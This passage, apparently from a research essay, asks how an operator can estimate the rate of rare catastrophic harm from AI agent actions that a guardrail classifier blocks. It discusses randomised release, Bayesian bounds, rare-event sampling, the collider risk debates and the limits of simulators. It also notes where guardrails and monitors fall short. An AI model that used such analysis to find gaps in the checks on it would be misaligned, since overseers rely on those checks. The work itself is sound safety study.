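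Twenty harms may be acceptable if each one is a duplicate email, a failed software build or a charge that the company can refund, because these harms are small and the operator can repair them or pay for them. If each needless block costs $2 in lost work and each harm costs $50, the 1,000 releases save $1,960 and do $1,000 of damage, so the experiment pays for itself. At $1 million per harm, the damage would be $20 million.

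Randomly letting blocked actions through is hardest to defend for the harms whose probability people most want to know. Nobody can undo or compensate for a death, the publication of private medical records or the release of instructions for making a pathogen, so even one such harm is too many. Unlike patients in a trial, a stranger whose records an agent might leak has not agreed to take part, and the operator would have switched off a working protection on purpose.

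### Other ways to get outcomes

An operator can sometimes make an action reversible before allowing it. Anthropic's classifier doesn't check edits to files inside a project, because users can review them through version control. Similarly, whenever a deletion would be blocked, an operator could move the files to a hidden folder, delete them permanently after 30 days, and count how often someone asks for them back. This works well for lost files but not for leaked ones, because it assumes that the harm appears within 30 days and that restoring the files removes it.

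Trials can also start small. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, suggest that a lender offer a very small loan to someone it would otherwise reject, or that an employer offer an internship. These trials cost less but correct the data more slowly, because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. Applying this approach to an agent assumes that deleting ten files does the same kind of harm as deleting 10,000. In the earlier example, the backup company closes accounts that delete more than 10,000 files in a day, so every small trial would succeed without revealing that harm. Yang and colleagues also bar the lender from experimenting with applicants who score below a set floor, so those applicants still have a propensity of zero. Their proof that the estimates become accurate assumes that scores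 follow a distribution with a single peak.

Another gradual approach is to loosen the threshold slightly and compare the new outcomes with what the operator had predicted. Cao calls this back-testing and uses it to set a minimum for the error in a theory of the mechanism. In simulations of weight-loss treatment, back-testing always detected that the theory wasn't exactly right. But it can't set a maximum for the error, so predictions for actions far above the threshold remain untested.

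The operator could send a random sample of blocked actions to a human reviewer instead of releasing it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona et al., 2026) studies systems that either make a prediction or ask for the true label, and never learn whether the predictions they acted on were right. If the system asks in a random fraction T^(−1/3) of T rounds, its expected coverage falls short of the target by at most the order of T^(−1/3). A million actions would require 10,000 questions, or 1%. The bound holds even if an adversary chose the sequence of cases in advance. It assumes that each answer is the true label, which neither a reviewer's opinion nor a run in a copy of the system can guarantee.

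Records from before the guardrail existed contain outcomes for everything the agent did. Using them assumes the agent, its users and the systems around it haven't changed in ways that affect harm. This assumption is plausible for a database command that has worked the same way for years, but a new version of an agent may propose actions the old one never tried. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses data from other settings to evaluate new actions and fixed policies. A company could do the same with records from firms that have looser guardrails, if it had reason to think the same actions do the same harm there.

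Natural experiments rely on randomness that nobody planned. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the unpredictability of users' clicks in place of a random policy, for websites that always show results in the same order. A guardrail built on a language model may give the same action slightly different scores on different runs, so actions near the threshold sometimes get through. The operator could estimate each action's propensity, meaning its chance of getting through, by scoring it many times. This method assumes that the variation is unrelated to how dangerous the action is, and it provides no outcomes for actions that score far above the threshold.

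Comparing groups that chose their own level of protection requires a stronger assumption. Anthropic examined coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and in 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The difference is encouraging, but a model graded the harm, and users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

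If the guardrail stopped working for an hour, the agent would carry out every action it proposed, including those with the highest scores. At the rates in the earlier example, the log for that hour would contain about 11 actions that the guardrail would normally block. The operator would have to assume that the hour was typical and that nobody had taken advantage of the failure.

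## Whether ordinary outcomes say anything about catastrophes

If an operator can't release the most dangerous actions, the evidence about catastrophes must come from ordinary actions, nearly all of which did no harm. A long record without a catastrophe is some evidence that catastrophes are unlikely, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is with simple arithmetic.

Suppose an agent carries out n independent actions, each with probability p of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 9,600 actions without a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, the limit is about one in 3,200. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million actions without a catastrophe,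 or about 4.7 million actions if one catastrophe occurs. Testing an aircraft against the US limit of one failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340,000 years.

Conformal prediction has a similar limit. With a target miss rate of one in a million, the threshold is finite only with at least 999,999 calibration cases. Even then, if one action in two million causes a catastrophe, prediction sets that always contain only "no catastrophe" meet the target and miss every catastrophe, like the "no harm" sets in the earlier example. To rule out such sets, the operator has to choose a target miss rate below the catastrophe rate. A finite threshold then requires so many calibration cases that we would expect about one of them to be a catastrophe.

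It's easy to read too much into a short record without failures. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, made a tool fail at random at rates chosen in advance. At the three lowest rates, from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, no call failed in any of 90 sets of trials. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that language models often gave no unsafe answers to a prompt in up to three tries but gave some when researchers sampled more answers, even at the setting that makes answers least random. At 95% confidence, three safe answers rule out only failure rates above 63%.

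### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. For example, they may have verified a simple emergency brake or have records from similar systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with a record without failures, but it normally needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When nothing has failed, the result depends heavily on that prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

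Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose that before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, and certain that no car can do better than one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles. The question is how many fatality-free miles would make the assessor 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

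The worst-case prior puts 90% of the probability on a car that only just meets the goal and 10% on a car that is very slightly worse than a human driver. A much worse car would probably have killed someone during a long test, but a car just over the limit is hard to detect. The prior odds in favour of the safe car are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a fatality, because the slightly worse car has about a 47% chance of driving that far without one, while the safe car almost always would.

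| Method | Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Not used | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 10% | 476 million |

No amount of driving can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not said how likely they think the car is to be safer than the goal requires.

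A single fatality greatly increases the mileage required. For a stricter claim, at most 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, the same beliefs require about 186 million miles without a fatality but 3.9 billion with one. In the second case, the worst-case prior puts its 90% on a nearly perfect car, so the fatality is strong evidence for the less safe car that has the remaining 10%.

Software updates also weaken the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The new version needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse than the old one, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident.

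The calculation is simpler if the assessor thinks a catastrophe may be impossible. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, start from a single belief, a confidence θ that the system can never fail catastrophically. Their result implies that after n uses without a catastrophe,

expected chance of catastrophe at the next use ≤ (1 − θ)/(θ × e × n)

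where e is about 2.718. With θ = 90%, a limit of one in a million takes about 41,000 uses instead of 3 million. With θ = 50%, it takes about 368,000. These limits apply to an average over the assessor's beliefs, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rule of three, but most of the saving comes from the assessor's confidence. If the assessor can say how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges, a method in Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues' *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) gives a lower limit as well as an upper one.

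A prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many demands software must handle without a failure before an assessor can give it about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the answer is 4,602. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and assumes the worst within each range, the answer rises to 46,861. They also note that the results can change significantly if failures are even slightly correlated.

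To use this method, an AI developer would need independent grounds for the initial confidence, such as a spending limit that a bank enforces. The agent's clean record can't provide them, because the calculation would then count that record twice.

### Sampling rare outputs

Researchers can run a language model as often as they can afford, so they don't have to wait for a rare output to appear in use. Plain sampling is still expensive. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million runs. Subset simulation, which engineers have used for over two decades to estimate the chance that structures fail, needs far fewer. It defines a series of events F₁, F₂, … F_L, each contained in the one before and the last being failure, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

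P(F_L) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_L | F_{L−1})

Five factors of 0.1 make one in 100,000. A typical procedure is:

1. Draw 20,000 random cases and score each one by how close it comes to failure.
2. Keep the top tenth and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Generate 20,000 new cases above the threshold by making random changes to the ones kept, using a rule that preserves the original distribution.
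4. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, then multiply the proportions.

This uses about 100,000 runs instead of 10 million. The score is hard to define because there is no obvious measure of how close a harmless reply came to being harmful.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds the score from the internal states of Llama Guard, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The paper estimates how often a model would break its safety rules when a small fraction of its users try to make it do so. For fractions of at least one in 1,000, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

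Wang and colleagues estimate the violation rate by multiplying the probability of a high score by precision/recall, because a high score isn't the same as a violation. Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score highly. If one case in 10,000 scores highly, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, the violation rate is two in 10,000. The method reduces the amount of sampling, but measuring recall still requires labelled violations.

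*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to a model's internal activations. Some events are harder to divide into levels. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an agent either deletes important data or doesn't. They instead use importance sampling, changing the model's weights to make the event more common and then correcting for the change. If an output has a probability of one in a billion under the original model and 1% under the altered one, each occurrence counts as one ten-millionth of an event.

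The method was tested on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. These results are impressive for such rare events, but the models tested, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, are far smaller than those that run today's agents.

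All of these methods estimate how often a model produces an output. How often the world turns that output into a catastrophe is a separate factor:

P(catastrophe through this output) = P(output) × P(catastrophe | output)

Suppose sampling shows that an agent issues a command to wipe a hospital's records once in 10 million runs. If the command has a 50% chance of causing deaths, the chance of a catastrophe per run is one in 20 million. If backups and paper records reduce that 50% to one in 10,000, the chance of a catastrophe per run is one in 100 billion. Further sampling gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent issues the command, but doesn't narrow the 5,000-fold range in how likely the command is to cause deaths.

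### Extrapolating from mild harm to severe harm

Operators can observe mild harm in the world, and may be able to extrapolate from it. Near misses relate to catastrophes through a conversion rate, whereas extreme-value theory uses the sizes of the harms on record. For a wide class of distributions, the values above a high threshold follow one of a few standard curves. When very large losses are relatively common, the curve is close to a power law:

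P(loss > x) ≈ P(loss > u) × (x/u)⁻ᵃ

Here u is the threshold, and a larger value of a means that big losses are rarer.

Suppose that 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions lost more than $10,000, and that 10 of those lost more than $100,000. A loss ten times as large is a tenth as common, so the exponent *a* is about 1. Since $10 million is 1,000 times the $10,000 threshold, the estimated probability that an action loses more than $10 million is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. With only 100 losses, *a* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, which gives a range of about 0.25 to 4 in a million. If no loss on record was above $10 million, the rule of three, which ignores the sizes of the losses, gives an upper limit of 30 in a million.

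Researchers have used the same idea to forecast rare behaviour in language models. According to Wang and colleagues, Jones and colleagues fitted extreme-value curves to the probabilities that individual queries elicit such behaviour, then extrapolated to larger numbers of queries.

The extra precision depends on severe harm arising in the same way as mild harm. Suppose the 100 losses all came from deleted files that staff had to recreate. If recreating every file would cost $2 million, the true probability of a $10 million loss from deletions is zero. But the agent could also lose $10 million by leaking customer records, and the sizes of the deletion losses are no evidence of how often it would do that. Even if the chance of a leak were one in 100,000 per action, ten times the extrapolated figure, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 100,000 actions.

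*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a real case of a missing mechanism. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

When a risk model also predicts smaller, more common disasters, Ord and colleagues recommend checking those predictions against the record. A model that fails this check is wrong somewhere, but passing it supports only the model's account of the mechanisms that small and large disasters share. Inferring a self-driving car's fatality rate from how often human drivers take over would be risky for similar reasons. In their study of road testing, Zhao and colleagues advise against extrapolating from the trend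 in takeovers.

### The collider debate

In 1999, physicists had to assess the risk of a catastrophe that had no milder versions to count. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to collide gold nuclei at record energies, and some people feared that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle containing strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might keep absorbing nuclei until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Theorists had good reasons to think this impossible, but many people also wanted empirical evidence.

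Nature had already run similar experiments. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, which is part of the evidence in the collider's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a possible loophole. A strangelet created on the Moon's surface would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. Two beams meeting head-on could create a slow one that survives. Their own argument therefore uses slow strangelets:

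1. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space with nearly equal energies, like the collider's beams.
2. Any slow strangelets they produced would collect in the gas that forms new stars.
3. A strangelet inside a star would convert it, in an explosion resembling a supernova.
4. A typical galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and strangelets could cause no more than half of them without astronomers noticing.
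5. The probability of producing a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision.

The collider would produce about 20 billion collisions a year for ten years, so the total risk was below 2 in 100 million.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that this doesn't follow. If the risk were as high as their bound allows, running it for that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

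Kent also objects to calling the ten-year bound reassuring. With a world population of 6 billion, it allows up to 120 expected deaths, and he thinks nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He argues, by comparison with British limits on radiation risk, that the chance of killing everyone should be well below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

The first version of the safety review stated that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Its authors withdrew such claims after Kent criticised them. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), notes that they also accepted in the revised review that all the empirical bounds would fail if strangelets had certain properties.

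Kent says that 2 in 100 million is an upper bound, not an estimate, and that the true risk may be zero. The rule of three also gives an upper bound. After 9,600 actions without a catastrophe, that bound is one in 3,200, even if a catastrophe is impossible. Kent recommends asking whether people would go ahead if the risk were equal to the bound.

Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Another objection is that Kent counts the experiment's possible harm but not its benefits. Kent partly accepts this, but replies that benefits could show only that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. Kent's reply seems right. The theoretical arguments were still a better reason for confidence in the collider than the bound was.

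### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the argument behind a very low number may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The catastrophe happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). Writing each term as a conditional probability gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

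A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe:

| Risk stated in the report | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1% |
| One in a billion | About one in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | About one in a million |

The correction barely changes the total for ordinary risks but makes up nearly all of it for tiny ones. The last row is plausible. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

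Ordinary outcomes help to estimate one part of the formula, the chance that an argument is flawed, because people can count mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as top journals do. Hospitals get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. The second term of the formula would then exceed the stated risk of 2 in a billion per year unless the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument were below about 7 in 10 million.

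To estimate the chance of a flaw more carefully, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. If each has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, given that the ones before it are, the chance of a flaw is again about 0.3%. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model failed at Castle Bravo. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a calculation mixed imperial and metric units.

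In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, since people can observe only a planet that has survived. But their corrected bound, 10⁻¹² per year, was lower than the original. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula depends heavily on P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Nobody can measure this probability, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it.

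Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano objected to a talk by Ord, arguing that the one in 1,000 figure could apply to anything. Ord replied that his analysis covered experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not those whose results people could put right later. The paper adds that something like dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answers the extreme case, but people still have to judge which mechanisms are plausible.

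Extra arguments can reduce the risk from a flaw in any one of them if they don't share weak points. Two independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, have a one in a million chance of both being flawed. The argument that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe had three parts. Black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the three together much stronger than any one alone, but still thought the risk needed further analysis.

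The same calculation applies to a guardrail. Suppose its world model puts the chance that a mass deletion causes permanent loss at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits a rule such as the backup company's limit on deletions, and a 10% chance of permanent loss when it does, the overall risk is about one in 10,000.

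## Whether a simulator or world model can label its own test

An operator who doubts the figure of one in a billion cannot check it against outcomes generated by the world model that produced it. If the model generated the outcomes of a million mass deletions, they would almost certainly include no losses, as the model predicts, even if the figure were wrong.

Suppose a world model gives each of 100,000 actions a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and the true chance is 2%. If the model also generates the outcomes, about 100 of them will be harmful, so the model will be calibrated on its own samples even though about 2,000 of the actions would cause harm if the agent executed them.

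The same thing happens with any model. Let q(x) be the harm probability that the model gives to case x, and let Y′ be a label that the model generates, which is 1 with probability q(x). Among the cases where q(x) equals some value v,

P(Y′ = 1 | q(x) = v) = v

The true rate of harm doesn't appear in this equation, so the model passes whatever that rate is. Generating more samples only brings the count closer to the prediction. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. Its coverage guarantee holds only for generated cases, because they are exchangeable with each other.

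Such a test can still reveal contradictions. A guardrail built on a language model may output a probability of harm and separately generate possible futures. If the probability is 0.1% but 3% of the futures contain harm, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The operator can't tell which without evidence from outside the model.

### How far real coverage can fall

A separate simulator can do better, depending on how closely its cases resemble real ones. Let P be the distribution of conformal scores on simulated cases and Q the distribution on real ones. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event A:

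d(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

It limits the loss of coverage as follows:

1. Calibrate on simulated cases to get a threshold τ. A new simulated case would score at or below τ with probability at least 1 − α.
2. For any fixed τ, "the score is at or below τ" is an event. Its probability under Q is therefore at most d(P, Q) lower than under P.
3. This holds for every value that τ could take, so it also holds on average over all the calibration sets that the simulator might have produced.

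Therefore

real coverage ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q)

Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, use this bound and point out that it concerns scores, not how the cases look. A crude simulator is good enough if the predictor makes the same errors on simulated cases as on real ones. But nobody can calculate Q without labelled real cases, so the bound explains when coverage will hold without guaranteeing that it does.

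The bound also gives little protection against rare harm. In the example, harmless cases score 0.001 and harmful ones 0.999. High scores make up 0.1% of simulated cases and 2% of real ones, so the distance is 1.9 percentage points. With a 99% target, every prediction set contains only "no harm". Coverage falls from 99.9% in the simulator to 98% in the real world, a loss equal to the distance, and the sets miss every harmful action. If a simulator were right about everything except that it never produced a one-in-a-million catastrophe, the distance would be only one in a million.

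### Degrees of dependence

*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), states that a world model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of the system under evaluation. It also depends on whether the simulated conditions cover the ones that matter. Independence is a matter of degree:

| Source of the labels | What a mismatch can reveal | Errors that can stay hidden |
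|---|---|---|
| The guardrail's own world model | Contradictions within the model | Any consistent error about the world |
| Another model trained on the same data | Accidents of training or design | Whatever the data omit or misrecord |
| An engineered simulator | False patterns learned from the data | Whatever the engineers also left out |
| A simulator tested against real outcomes | Errors on the kinds of action tested | Errors on other kinds of action |

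Suppose two teams train separate world models on the log of a guardrail that has always blocked mass deletions. The log contains no evidence of the backup company's limit on deletions, so both models give mass deletions a low probability of permanent loss. The survey calls this common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several components fail together.

An engineer who knows about the company's limit can write it into a simulator. The engineer may also state the conditions under which the simulator is valid, so that other people can check them. The validity of a learned simulator depends on assumptions about what its training data contain and how well it generalises from them.

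### Checking the computation with simulated data

Bayesian statisticians often test a model on data simulated from that same model, and they have a good reason to. They want to know whether their software computes the posterior correctly, and for most models nobody has an exact answer to compare it with. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a general test. For a program that infers an agent's harm rate from a log, it works like this:

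1. Draw a harm rate from the prior.
2. Simulate a log in which actions cause harm at that rate.
3. Run the program on the log and draw 99 samples from the posterior it computes.
4. Count how many of the 99 samples are below the rate from step 1.
5. Repeat many times and plot the counts.

If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Given the simulated log, the rate from step 1 is another draw from the exact posterior, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 draws. Conformal prediction relies on the same ranking argument. The shape of the plot also helps identify a fault. A hump in the middle means the computed posteriors are too wide on average, peaks at both ends mean they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

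A single comparison with a known true value is much less informative. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that a correct 95% interval misses 5% of the time, and that Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only when averaged over the prior, not for each particular true value.

The test doesn't show that the model is true. Suppose the prior allows only harm rates below 0.1%, while the real rate is 2%. Every simulated log is generated with a rate below 0.1%, so a correctly written program passes. Talts and colleagues state this limit and recommend a separate comparison of the model's predictions with real data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) adds the word "checking" to the method's name because the method measures departures from calibration rather than producing it.

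*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to check whether the program works for the data actually observed, since it might work for most simulated logs and fail on the real one. Like the original test, this version validates only the inference. It could still show whether a network trained to approximate a posterior, as in the Scientist AI proposal, does so accurately.

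### Models of open systems

Earth scientists had a similar dispute in the early 1990s about the numerical models they used to predict how contaminants would behave at proposed nuclear waste sites. The US Department of Energy wanted models to be validated, which it defined as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argue that nobody can establish this for a natural system.

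Their reason is that people can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where they have established every component independently. Groundwater models are open. Their inputs include the porosity of rock, which geologists can measure at only some places and usually on a much smaller scale than the model uses. The measurements rest on further assumptions. Oreskes and colleagues compare this to an author who plans to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author goes out because of a death in the family. The statement of intent was true, but nobody had thought to mention that circumstance.

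A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is true, because a different model might have made the same prediction, or two errors might have cancelled out. Treating it as proof would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Successful predictions do make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. If a prediction fails, something in the model is wrong, though it may be hard to find out what.

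Oreskes and colleagues also criticise the practice of tuning a model on half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. The model typically fits the second half poorly, so the modellers tune it again, and that half becomes calibration data too. Even a good match with the past may not last, because small input errors can become important over longer periods and the system itself can change.

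This standard is so demanding that, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, it rules out verifying any scientific hypothesis, not just computer models. Rykiel (1996) reports that ecologists disagreed about validation. Some considered it essential, some considered it impossible, and others thought people could only invalidate a model. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg points out that many models are deliberately idealised, so a theory about confirming truths is a poor guide to judging them.

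A guardrail needs harm probabilities that are about right, not a true model. For actions that the agent executes, an operator can check those probabilities by counting outcomes, which is a good reply to Oreskes and colleagues. Their argument is much stronger for actions that nobody takes, because there are no outcomes to count and the operator has to rely on the model being right about how harm occurs. It also limits Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking of world models, which requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Engineers could prove that a model follows from certain equations and inputs, but not that those equations and inputs include everything that affects the outcome.

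### Spacecraft in synthetic and real images

In two studies from 2026, researchers calibrated on simulated cases and then tested on real ones. Both studies concern spacecraft that use camera images to estimate another craft's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Very few real images of craft in orbit have known poses, so engineers train on computer-generated ones. Both studies used SPEED+, a data set with about 60,000 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 real photographs of a mockup, 6,740 in diffuse light and 2,791 in harsh, direct light.

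Chenni and colleagues calibrated conformal prediction sets on synthetic images. In the table below, a silent failure is a set that looks normal but doesn't contain the true pose. The other misses were empty sets, which an operator can recognize as failures.

| Target coverage | Real coverage, diffuse light | Real coverage, harsh light | Silent failures, diffuse | Silent failures, harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
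| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 8.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 26.0% |

With a 95% target, real coverage was almost 97% in both kinds of light, so an operator who had tested only that level would have concluded that the calibration carried over. By the bound above, the fall from 70% to 1.5% means the simulated and real scores in harsh light were at least about 68 points apart.

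The team then used image-translation models to make the synthetic calibration images look like the photographs, without changing the poses. At the 90% target, this raised real coverage to between 92% and 94% and reduced silent failures to about 3%. But the prediction sets became much larger, and when the target was 95%, coverage fell slightly short. The translation models had learned from unlabelled photographs taken under the same lighting as the test photographs, which a mission might not have in advance.

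In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) tested a deliberately simple pose estimator. Regions calibrated to contain 90% of rotation errors did so on new synthetic images. On photographs, with the more accurate versions of the estimator, they contained only 21–38% of errors in diffuse light and 9–15% in harsh light. Adapting the network to unlabelled photographs reduced its errors but raised coverage only to 24–40% in diffuse light and 11–20% in harsh light.

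Progress in the simulator was also a poor guide to progress on real images. For one version of the estimator, more training data and better features reduced the average rotation error on synthetic images from about 95 to 59 degrees. On real images in harsh light, the error fell only from 117 to 114 degrees, compared with about 126 for random guessing. The renderer uses a simplified formula for reflections and misses much of the glare from foil and metal.

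In both studies, the simulator's labels were correct because the simulator had placed the satellite, and only the images were unrealistic. When a simulator supplies harm labels, the simulated outcomes may also be wrong.

### Video world models

*CaliBench*, by Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), tests whether video world models produce random outcomes with the right frequencies. The team chose nine scenes with known probabilities, including a die, a roulette wheel and a ball falling through rows of pegs. They generated 32 videos of each scene with each of six models, changing only the random seed. A vision-language model labelled the outcomes, and its labels matched those of human annotators on about 94% of a sample.

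Of the 54 combinations of scene and model, 44 had enough usable videos for a test. The models were significantly miscalibrated in 28 of those 44. The other 16 are inconclusive, because a test with 32 videos detects only large errors. The models usually produced too few different outcomes. The die landed on the same face in all 32 of Veo 3.1's die videos. If someone used those videos as labels, a predictor that gave that face a probability of 100% would look perfectly calibrated, although the true probability is one in six.

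A world model with this bias is likely to leave out rare harms, and a small test may not reveal the omission. For example, a roulette ball should land on green in one spin in 37, so even a perfect model would produce no green in 32 videos about 42% of the time.

*WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined cause and effect by running matching actions in video world models and in the Unity physics engine. In one scene, a rolling ball should hit and topple an object, setting off a row of dominoes. Project Genie, Google's world model, produced the complete chain in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 13 of 15 for Unity under the same automated judge. Yet the judge's accuracy on questions about individual steps was 90% for Project Genie's videos and 100% for Unity's. An agent's actions often do harm through several steps, so a model that gets most single steps right may still estimate the final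 harm poorly.

In a billiards scene, the two models tested followed the ball's path fairly closely, but their errors in momentum and energy were 27% and 23%, about five times Unity's measured error of 4.9%. These figures measure how far the models are from Unity, which is itself an engineered simulator. Unity is a reasonable reference for colliding balls, but Hu and colleagues describe its behaviour as stylised for sloshing liquid, another of the scenes.

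### World models written by language models

A language model can also write a world model as code or structured data that people can inspect. This should make mistakes easier to find, and a planner or verifier can use the result directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models each write three world models for each of nine simple games. Of the 135 results, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1 and every action leads to a defined state. Only 28 exactly matched the researchers' own reference models. The average score for structural match was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

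A model that passes the mechanical checks is consistent with itself but may still be false. Claude Opus 5's model of one game had 101 states and included bids that the rules excluded, so a planner using it would be solving a different game.

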